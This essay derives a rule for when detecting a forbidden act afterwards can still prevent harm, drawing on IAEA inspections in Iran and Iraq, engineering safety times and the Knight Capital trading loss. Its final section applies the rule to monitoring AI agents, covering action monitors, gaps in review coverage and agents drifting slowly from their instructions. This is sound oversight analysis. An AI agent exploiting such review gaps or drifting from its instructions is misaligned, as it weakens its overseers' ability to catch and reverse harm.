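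Finding all 440.9 kg would not prove that Iran had never removed any of it, either. Iran could have taken some of the uranium and replaced it by enriching part of the low-enriched stock at a plant that inspectors had not seen. It could also have moved everything and brought it back. Inspectors can't recover footage from cameras that were not recording in 2025, and the state keeps the only records of that time. Thorne described buildings in Iraq that someone had wrecked further after the bombing, debris scattered to cover traces, and burned documents. In 1991, Iraq kept inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment they were looking for was gone when they got in.

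Inspectors could still recover much of the missing information. If they found the original cylinders with their seals unbroken, they would have good evidence that nobody had opened them. Large missing amounts would also be harder to explain away than small ones. But the IAEA would have to reconstruct what happened from physical traces and Iranian records, and confidence in such a reconstruction tends to fall as the gap in monitoring grows.

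### From the Board to the Security Council

Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. On 9 September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran took no steps to carry it out. By November, inspectors had visited some of the 13 nuclear facilities that the attacks spared but none of the seven they hit, Reuters reported in *IAEA says Iran's uranium stock is 'long overdue'*. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding cooperation, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

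On 27 February 2026 the IAEA told its members that it couldn't provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It drew attention to Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the 60 per cent material and had declared a new enrichment plant. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again the next day. In March the IAEA's director general, Grossi, said the agency believed a significant amount of the 60 per cent uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan.

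On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Council action was unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China hold vetoes and had condemned the resolution as lacking a legal basis. The sanctions that followed the Board's 2006 report had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal but returned in 2025, so the Council could no longer threaten to restore them.

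The Board's report came 15 months after the inspectors lost access. At a Security Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran to grant access immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In Iran's case, governments knew about the problem from the first day but could not agree on a remedy. Bombing, one of the remedies some of them chose, had ended the inspections.

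In its next report, on 13 November, the IAEA singled out the new plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in the tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location was unknown, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the diplomats are right, Iran's most highly enriched uranium and a plant that could enrich it further may be in the same underground complex. Nobody has said publicly that the plant is running, and Iranian officials said in 2025 that the damage to their other plants had stopped enrichment.

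Since February, inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr power reactor, which they visited twice in the three months before the report. The IAEA proposed that Iran accept "technical and gradual measures" to restore full inspections. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the attacks had caused the loss of knowledge and that the IAEA was blaming the victim. He asked whether the information inspectors collected could guide new strikes, and pointed to American threats and to rewards offered for information about Iran's nuclear sites and scientists. *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (Al-Ahed News, 2026) reported that Iran would consider each inspection request separately. Najafi also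 claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations, but said it had not done so.

Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran had credible assurances that they would not recur. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it had condemned the strikes, as Republic World reported in *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). He said that Iran built facilities underground because they were vulnerable, not to hide them.

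The four Western governments replied that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports that they also quoted Grossi as saying repeatedly that there was no technical reason why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites. Grossi's statement answers the claim that access is physically impossible, but not Iran's fear of being bombed again. The United States had been at war with Iran for nine months, and its air force would want to know the exact location of 440 kg of uranium. Iran's fear is a better reason for special arrangements to protect the data than for a 17-month refusal, though it is hard to see what arrangement Iran would trust.

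### "Cannot verify" and "has diverted"

In the November report, the IAEA wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. This describes the limits of the IAEA's knowledge and is not a finding that Iran has diverted uranium. The stock could still be in the tunnels, the strikes could have destroyed part of it, or Iran could have moved it to protect it or to use it in a weapon. In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stock was where it had been before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). That impression has some value, but satellites that monitor the tunnel entrances can't count the cylinders inside.

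Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of diversion, because a government might keep them away either because it had diverted uranium or because it feared an air raid. Iraq offers an example of each possibility. Its government had planned to put irradiated fuel into a bomb, but its staff moved the fuel during the bombing and handed it over a few months later. After inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, Albright feared that it was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons, but noted that no evidence had emerged that it had bought material abroad. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

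Still, the Board may report a state whose material the IAEA cannot verify, since otherwise a state could avoid any finding by keeping inspectors out. The difference between unverified uranium and proof of a bomb programme matters more when governments choose a response. Uncertainty about the uranium is a good reason to press for access, but a government that treats it as proof may go to war over a mistake.

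### What the record shows

Roberts, a political scientist at Virginia Tech, wrote in 2012 that there was "scant evidence" of the IAEA preventing a diversion in time. He looked at Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, and found that inspectors had detected the violation only in North Korea, with help from American satellite images. American intelligence discovered Iraq's programme, an opposition group exposed Iran's, and Libya announced its own. He thought the IAEA appeared to have met its timeliness goals in all four countries while the illegal work went on.

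This is a fair account of what inspectors found, but most of it has little to do with timeliness. The goals cover declared material, and these governments worked mainly with undeclared material or plants. Herman Nackaerts, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, acknowledged in 2011 that the system was "manifestly failing" to detect such activities. More frequent visits to declared stores would not have found a hidden electromagnetic separator. The claim that the IAEA met its goals in these four countries is also uncertain, because Roberts had no access to the agency's internal evaluations and wrote elsewhere in the paper that it rarely met its goals.

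Iraq's crash programme is a better test because it involved declared uranium and a deadline. It supports Roberts, since even if every inspection had gone as planned, the inspectors would have arrived after the uranium metal was due.

The usual reply is that the record includes only failures, because nobody reports a success when a government considers taking safeguarded uranium, expects inspectors to notice and gives up the idea. That is true, but the record would also contain no successes if safeguards deterred nobody, so the reply needs evidence of deterrence.

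Iraq provides a little evidence that inspections deter diversion. It held 1.77 tonnes of safeguarded low-enriched uranium from Italy, which could have greatly sped up enrichment in its separators, and a 1987 study for the programme assumed a stock of almost exactly that size. Iraq never diverted the Italian uranium. Instead, it tried unsuccessfully to get unsafeguarded uranium abroad and spent more than $1 billion on secret enrichment. Inspections may have helped push it onto this slower, more expensive route, but the Tarmiya plant was so far behind schedule that Iraq had little use for the Italian uranium.

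Similar evidence comes from after the war. Albright called the IAEA's monitoring of Iraq in the 1990s a "powerful deterrent" while it lasted, and a deputy leader of the UN inspections said that frequent visits had prevented weapons work at the declared sites. Neither claim covers hidden sites. Roberts himself offered South Korea as a possible success. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under an additional protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched uranium as recently as 2000. The disclosure came at least four years after the experiments, but without an accusation or a defector.

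Deterrence also depends on what a government has to lose. In August 1990 Iraq was already under UN sanctions and facing a possible war, and its leaders ordered the diversion despite the risk that inspectors would report Iraq to the Security Council. The inspections did affect the timing, since Iraq planned to wait until after the November visit.

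## A general rule for when after-the-fact detection is enough

Iraq's plan in 1990 depended on having the uranium metal ready before inspectors returned. The same comparison of times applies wherever people act first and others review the records later. A record of a forbidden act prevents a given harm only if:

detection lag + response time < time to irreversible harm

The detection lag and the time to irreversible harm are both measured from the act, and the response time starts when the lag ends. Suppose a clerk wires company money to his own account on Monday morning, and the bank can recall a payment for up to three days. A manager who reviews payments every evening and needs a day to arrange a recall gets the money back, but one who reviews them on Friday mornings loses it, even though the ledger is equally accurate in both cases.

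Leonard Weiss's test of timely warning is the same inequality in a different order, with a finished nuclear device as the irreversible harm.

### What the rule assumes

One of the rule's three premises is that a record has no effect until someone able to respond reads it or a program acts on it. A more detailed log doesn't shorten the lag if nobody opens it. Once someone does, the detail can shorten the response, because a reader who sees at once who did what has less to investigate.

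The rule also assumes that somebody can stop or reverse the harm. If nobody can, even immediate detection is not enough. When a response has several stages, only the stage that stops the harm has to finish before the deadline. A bank that freezes the clerk's account within three days can take months to settle who owns the money.

The last premise is that, after some point, no available response can restore what was lost. This is not true of every harm. An accountant can correct a mistyped figure in a private ledger next week or next year, so an annual review is enough unless someone relies on the figure in the meantime.

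The rule follows from these premises by simple arithmetic, and a critic could fairly call it a truism. But organisations do choose review intervals that break it, as the IAEA did with its one-month goal for plutonium metal.

### Precedents in security and engineering

Specialists in computer security, machine safety and nuclear site protection already use versions of this inequality. They wrote about alarms, shutdown systems and guards rather than records in general, so applying it to records depends on the three premises.

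Winn Schwartau, an American writer on computer security, set out his version in a journal article, as Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, and in the book *Time Based Security* a year later. In a later magazine article, Schwartau gave the basic formula as:

P > D + R

P is how long a protective device holds out against an attacker, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to react. Schwartau pointed out that bank vault makers already measure protection this way, by how long a torch of a given temperature takes to burn through the wall. He thought nobody could measure P for a computer network, so he cautiously set it at zero. The attacker then has free access for D + R, which is called the exposure time.

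His first example is a jewellery shop whose window breaks at one blow. The alarm detects the break in a second and the police arrive in two minutes, so the exposure time is 121 seconds. But the steps he listed for the police add up to between two and five minutes, depending on the drive. Two minutes is the right figure for robbers, who need to leave before the fastest police car arrives, but the shop's owner should plan for five, which makes the exposure time 301 seconds.

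In Schwartau's network example, software detects an intrusion in 10 seconds. It takes two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a computer and two minutes to fix the problem, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau added that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

Schwartau's protection time ends when the attacker gets in, which is before the damage is final. An intruder who has just entered a network may need another hour to copy the files. Schwartau's formula is therefore stricter than the general rule, which uses the time to irreversible harm. No network can satisfy his formula if its protection time is zero, so he advised managers to ask how much damage an attacker could do during the exposure time.

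In machine safety, the rule can take the form of a distance. US rules for mechanical power presses, which stamp metal parts, assume that a worker's hand moves at 63 inches a second. J. J. Keller (2024), a publisher of compliance guides, worked through the formula for presses with two hand controls:

minimum distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time

If the press takes half a second to stop, the controls have to be more than 31.5 inches from the point where it closes, so that a hand leaving the controls needs more than half a second to get there. Some presses use a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks one. For these, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, adds the response times of the sensor and the controls to the stopping time. The designer can lengthen the time to harm by moving the light curtain farther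 from the press.

Chemical engineers use the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from a British engineering association, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't work. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* gives a definition from the same family of standards that ends slightly earlier, when preventive action has to be complete. The second definition is closer to the time to irreversible harm, because a valve that finishes closing just as the vessel bursts has closed too late to prevent the harm.

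Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimated this period from the moment an alarm sounds:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. One alarm sounded when the gas leaving a compressor reached 80°C, and the equipment's limit was 120°C. If the gas warmed by 4°C a minute, the operator would have ten minutes. An industry guideline recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to notice an alarm, understand it, decide what to do and act. In all three simulated faults, the available time was well below that, so they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard. Their finding is the closest parallel to a person reading a log, because it shows a human response can be too slow even when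 detection is almost immediate.

Car makers use the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time:

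fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

### The critical detection point

Guards at nuclear sites have to reach thieves or saboteurs before they finish. In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, Matter (2007) called this the principle of timely detection. He defined the critical detection point as the last detection device on an intruder's route that leaves guards enough time to respond before the intruder finishes.

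ORNL's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a set of training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, includes an example in which the guards need 100 seconds. The analyst adds up the thieves' remaining tasks, working backwards from the fence:

| Remaining task | Duration | Time left when the task starts |
|---|---|---|
| Release the material from its tie-downs | 60 seconds | 110 seconds |
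| Leave by the emergency exit | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Cross the open ground | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Climb the fence | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

If an alarm sounds when the thieves start on the tie-downs, the guards arrive with 10 seconds to spare. If the first alarm is at the emergency exit, they arrive 50 seconds after the thieves have gone. The critical detection point is therefore at the tie-downs. Better sensors at the exit or the fence might help the police later but would not help the guards stop this theft.

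In another example from ORNL, the guards needed 140 seconds to arrive, but the door alarm gave them only 100. The proposed improvements included restraints on the containers, which would take the thieves another 60 seconds to cut. The door alarm would then give 160 seconds of warning, and the guards could arrive in time without moving any faster.

Guards who arrive in time must still overcome the intruders. Matter calculated the effectiveness of a site's protection by multiplying the probability that the guards interrupt the intruders by the probability that they then overcome them. If the guards arrive in time in 90 per cent of attacks and win 80 per cent of the resulting fights, they stop 72 per cent of attacks. Detection after the critical point does not increase the probability of interruption.

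Not all of these precedents are independent. Schwartau drew on shops, homes and bank vaults, which people protected with alarms long before they had computer networks. The engineering versions deal with machine faults rather than attackers, so the comparison is useful for accidents as well as crimes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The details are in the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

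In late July, Knight began installing new code on its order router, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and had not retested the function. Orders with the setting switched on therefore started Power Peg on the eighth server, where it kept sending new orders after the original ones were complete.

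At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight employees messages that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. In the 45 minutes or so after the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

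Before the market opened, the detection lag was too long. The emails arrived at once and included the name of the faulty function, and Knight had 89 minutes after the first one to take the router offline, but nobody read them in time. Reading them might not have been enough, since staff would still have had to work out what they meant. The SEC called the emails only a "potential opportunity" to fix the problem.

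After the market opened, senior staff quickly noticed a large volume of positions building up, but Knight's response failed. The firm had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The account that collected the unwanted trades also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

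A better team could have reduced the loss but not prevented it. If the unwanted positions grew evenly to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and would have passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second, before anyone could respond. Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had gone through, gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

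Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, already required brokers with direct market access to have controls that act before orders reach the market. These controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and erroneous orders such as duplicates or those with the wrong price or size. The SEC noted that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Under the general rule, human review after the trade comes too late, because a completed trade commits the broker at once and the price may move within seconds. A prior check stops the order before there is anything to reverse.

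Knight had some prior checks, but most were in the systems that handled orders before the router, so they could not catch orders that the router itself created. A prior check only works if it comes after the last step at which the error can arise. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

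### Deterrence after the fact

Records can prevent harm even if nobody reads them for years, because an employee who expects an audit may decide not to steal. Late detection can therefore be useful as a deterrent, but the general rule concerns what a record can do once someone has acted.

Deterrence also has a deadline, because a penalty can only deter someone if others can still impose it after they detect the act. Schwartau described how, during the Cold War, the United States had roughly 18 to 22 minutes to launch its missiles after a Soviet attack began. The launch was meant to make the Soviet Union expect retaliation, though it would not have saved American cities, and it had to happen before the incoming missiles destroyed the American ones. An embezzler may remain within reach of the courts for years, but a state may be much harder to punish once it has a working weapon, because other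 governments then have more to fear from a confrontation.

Even a timely penalty deters only people who expect it and care about it, and the prospect of discovery did not stop Iraq's leaders in 1990. Accidents are even harder to deter, since nobody at Knight chose to run the old code. Fear of a penalty can make managers more careful, but the risk of trading losses already gave Knight a much stronger reason. Its trading loss was 38 times what it paid to the SEC.

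### Learning from the last case

Records also help people prevent similar harms, and the deadline for that is the next occurrence. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then limited the system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added a test-data check to a checklist.

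The SEC found that after its first loss, Knight had tried only to prevent the same problem from recurring, without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. About ten months later, its router sent such orders. Ten months was probably enough time to add a control to the router, so Knight's failure to learn from the first loss was not due to a lack of time.

Learning from a harm afterwards comes too late when the aim is to prevent it from happening even once. For example, if a neighbouring state gets its first nuclear weapon, a thorough investigation of how it did so can only help with the next country.

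### Compensation and partial losses

Money can reverse many losses. If a shop overcharges a customer, a refund a month later repairs nearly all the harm, and an accurate record makes that refund possible. For such harms, detection has to come before the claim expires, the records disappear or the payer runs out of money, so a monthly or yearly review may be soon enough.

Knight's case shows that compensation can be difficult even when the harm is purely financial. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Compensating the losers exactly would have required estimating what each price would have been without Knight's orders. Knight was also short of capital after its own loss.

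Money can't undo every harm. Schwartau acknowledged that his method does not apply equally to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A company can restore a file that an intruder altered or restart a server, but it can't make people forget a secret they have read. Similarly, payment after a death may help the family, but it doesn't undo the harm.

Nor is there always a single moment at which a harm becomes final. Even a finished bomb can be dismantled, though usually only if its owner agrees or loses a war. Where losses build up gradually, managers can choose a loss that they want to avoid and work out the deadline for it. At Knight the average loss was about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. If it grew evenly, the deadlines would have been:

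| Loss to stay below | Time for detection and response |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 6 seconds |
| $7.5 million | 44 seconds |
| $50 million | 5 minutes |
| $460 million | 45 minutes |

A written instruction to disconnect the router as soon as something looked wrong might have kept the loss below $50 million, but only an automatic control could have kept it below $1 million. Whether after-the-fact detection was enough therefore depends on how much Knight was willing to lose.

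### Uncertain deadlines and opponents who choose them

Nobody knows the time to irreversible harm exactly. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that even in car safety, where engineers can record the moment of a fault precisely, they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The usual answer is to leave a margin. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discussed a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. Its response slows with age as valves stick and sensors get dirty, and starting at half the limit leaves room for the response to slow by about 7 per cent a year for ten years. Dearden found the 50 per cent figure somewhat arbitrary and preferred a margin that suits the equipment.

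Another approach is to treat the times as probability distributions. Some software for nuclear sites models delays and response times as bell curves, and Tsvetkov proposed simulations to estimate how often guards would need more time than intruders after the critical detection point. In the tie-down example, the guards have a margin of 10 seconds. If their time and the thieves' time vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the standard deviation of the difference is about 21 seconds, and the guards arrive too late in about 32 per cent of attacks. Cutting this to 5 per cent requires a margin of about 35 seconds.

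An adversary can choose the route and the date, so Matter rated a site by its least protected route, not the average. Adversaries can also lengthen the detection lag and the response time. Schwartau's robbers might cut the telephone line, and thieves at a nuclear site might disable a sensor or draw some of the guards away. A cautious calculation for an adversary therefore uses the shortest plausible time to harm and the longest plausible lag and response time. A typical range may be enough for accidents, with more caution where the damage would be severe.

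Physical limits on the speed of an attack can make after-the-fact detection enough, without prior checks, even under worst-case planning. A well-prepared state still needs about a week to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, so daily checks with a fast response could work. Knight's orders left no such delay in which to respond.

### The cost of false alarms

Inspectors at plutonium plants face a trade-off between missed losses and false alarms. This trade-off also affects response time, because staff have to sort real alarms from false ones. Akintoye and Harrow's method includes a review of which alarms operators need, to keep the number manageable. Knight's 97 emails were accurate, but they were routine messages that people were used to ignoring.

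Whether to act on a doubtful alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that disconnecting the router for five minutes would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business. Leaving a real fault running for those five minutes would have cost about $51 million at the average rate of loss. Disconnecting would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above about 2 per cent.

Acting quickly is riskier if the response could do irreversible harm. A firm that disconnects a router because of a false alarm can reconnect it, but a government that bombs a neighbour by mistake can't undo the deaths. Organisations can act quickly on weak evidence if the first step is easy to reverse, such as freezing an account, and wait for better evidence before taking steps they can't reverse. The harm from false alarms therefore affects how fast an organisation should try to act, but not how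 fast it would have to act to prevent the original harm.

### A narrower rule

The rule still holds in a narrower form despite these objections. After a forbidden act, a record of it can help prevent a particular harm only if someone learns of the act in time to complete an effective response before that harm becomes irreversible. Timely detection does not guarantee prevention, because guards can arrive in time and lose the fight, and technicians can respond promptly and make the fault worse.

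An organisation that can't meet the condition may still have good reasons to keep the record, since the condition doesn't apply to deterrence, compensation or preventing later cases. To prevent the harm itself, the organisation has to detect the act sooner, respond faster, require a check before the act, or slow the harm down, as ORNL did with the container restraints.

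## Applying the rule to organisations run by AI agents

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company gave the figure in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarised. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

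Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies. Anthropic did let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and one of the company's founders acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

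### Reviewers and their workload

The best independent evidence on supervision comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of new pull requests. The total had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

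| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The quality measures hardly changed. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI and had no limit on AI spending, so other firms may have changed less.

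Reviewers elsewhere describe a similar strain. Most respondents to a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests and complained of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

AI reviewers may not remove the bottleneck. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* and found that those who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to try AI review. Only 9 per cent of those invited took part.

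Anthropic relies mainly on automated checks. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* and Mint reported, from the company's post, that a monitor screens every agent action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor examined more than 1 billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' work) a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

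According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic judges its oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate. Latency is roughly the detection lag. Coverage is easier to misread, because a monitor that examines every action may still fail to recognise a harmful one. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones went ahead.

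### Nuclear terms for AI agents

An organisation can adapt four of the IAEA's terms to set review intervals. The table's illustrative examples describe a shop whose agents pay suppliers and refund customers.

| Nuclear term | Equivalent for AI agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The smallest act, or sum of acts, that does unacceptable harm | $50,000 in wrong payments |
| Conversion time | The time from an unauthorised step to irreversible harm | 72 hours, until the bank can no longer recall a payment |
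| Timeliness goal | The longest permitted review interval for a class of action | 44 hours |
| Protracted diversion | Slow drift from instructions | $500 a day in refunds that the policy doesn't allow |

The IAEA's significant quantity rests partly on physics, but the shop's managers have to choose theirs. They also have to apply it to all the agents combined, because 1,000 agents that may each spend $1,000 without approval can together spend $1 million. For some kinds of harm, the significant quantity is a single act, such as publishing one patient's medical record.

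The shop's managers can also assume, as the IAEA does, that all the preparation is finished. If an agent has already entered a false supplier in the accounts, only the payment remains, so the managers should count the 72 hours from the payment and not rely on the time that setting up the supplier would take.

The review interval then follows from the general rule. In the worst case, an agent acts just after a review, and nobody sees the act until a reviewer has worked through the next batch of records. If reading a batch takes 4 hours and arranging a recall takes 24, the interval has to be shorter than:

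72 − 4 − 24 = 44 hours

A daily review meets this limit, but a review every working morning does not, because the 72 hours between the Friday and Monday reviews use up the whole recall period and leave no time for the review itself. If the managers copied the IAEA's approach to plutonium metal, where the goal is three times the longest conversion time, they would review payments every nine days.

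Drift is harder to detect because each act may look acceptable. Suppose the shop tells its agents to refund customers only for faulty goods, and the agents gradually become more generous. At $500 a day, the unauthorised refunds reach $50,000 after 100 days. A reviewer who looks at individual refunds may approve them all. A monthly comparison of total refunds with the faulty goods returned, which is the shop's equivalent of closing the material balance, would reveal the problem after about $15,000. According to Mint, Anthropic describes a similar division of work, with monitoring meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

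People can drift too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers tracked merged pull requests, and that number rose as they had hoped. But the managers could not tell from it that people were reading less of the code.

### Classes of action by time to irreversible harm

Several papers from 2026 propose sorting agents' actions by how far someone can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels, ranging from actions that only read data to effects that nobody can take back, such as disclosure. They set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

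- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- the person or agent responsible can put it back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

They point out that an action log may meet the first condition without meeting the other two. It may not meet even the first, since an entry recording that an agent deleted a file doesn't contain the file.

The table sorts seven classes of action by how much time they usually leave, longest first. The order is a judgement based on how each kind of harm becomes final, because nobody has measured these times comparably across organisations.

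| Class of action | When the harm becomes irreversible | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text | When someone sends it, publishes it or relies on it | Log review |
| Staged code | When it goes live and affects users or data | Log review, then a prior check on release |
| Deletion with a backup | When the backup expires, or when restoring it would destroy later work | Log review within that time |
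| Payments | When the recall period ends or the recipient has spent the money | Log review for small sums, a prior check for large ones |
| Deletion without a backup | At once | Prior check |
| Disclosure of secrets | When an outsider reads or copies them | Prior check |
| Intrusion into outside systems | On entry or soon afterwards | Prior check |

Draft text does almost no harm while it stays inside the organisation. A manager can read a sample of drafts once a month if agents can't send them. If agents can send drafts, the manager should treat sending as a separate action.

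Staged code has been written by an agent and stored for release but does not yet run for users. A developer can remove a faulty change at any time before release, but afterwards restoring the old code may not repair the damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file doesn't retract a release, and recommends describing "undo" in terms of consequences. Log review is therefore enough while agents are writing code, but a check is needed before release. The software company's loss of human review thus matters more if merged code goes live automatically than if someone tests it first.

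A backup gives managers time, though possibly less than its expiry date suggests. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text, but it also erased any edits a colleague had made in the meantime. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for a person to settle. The tests used small files that Waghmare and Sufi had made themselves, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. Managers should therefore review deletions and edits before other people start building on them. If the agent can reach the backup, the action belongs in the class without a backup.

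Two papers treat payments differently from the shop example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists payments, served notices and deleted records as irreversible actions that need review first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also treats completed financial settlements as irreversible. The difference is partly one of timing, because a bank may be able to stop a payment before it settles but not afterwards. The amount also matters. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would cost too much. By that test, a shop that mistakenly refunds $20 can accept the loss, but a single payment large enough to threaten its survival needs approval beforehand, even if the bank offers a recall period.

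A record can't be restored once its only copy is deleted. Managers can move such deletions into a safer class by requiring a backup first, much as restraints on containers of nuclear material gave guards more time. For organisations with a lot of data, backups may be cheaper than having a person approve each deletion.

Whether it is enough to detect a disclosure afterwards depends on what was disclosed. A company that changes a leaked password before anyone uses it prevents most of the harm, but it can't change a customer's medical history. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the message. That rule is right for confidential material but stricter than it needs to be for a meeting notice with the wrong time, which *Task-State Governance* would let an agent correct with a cancellation message.

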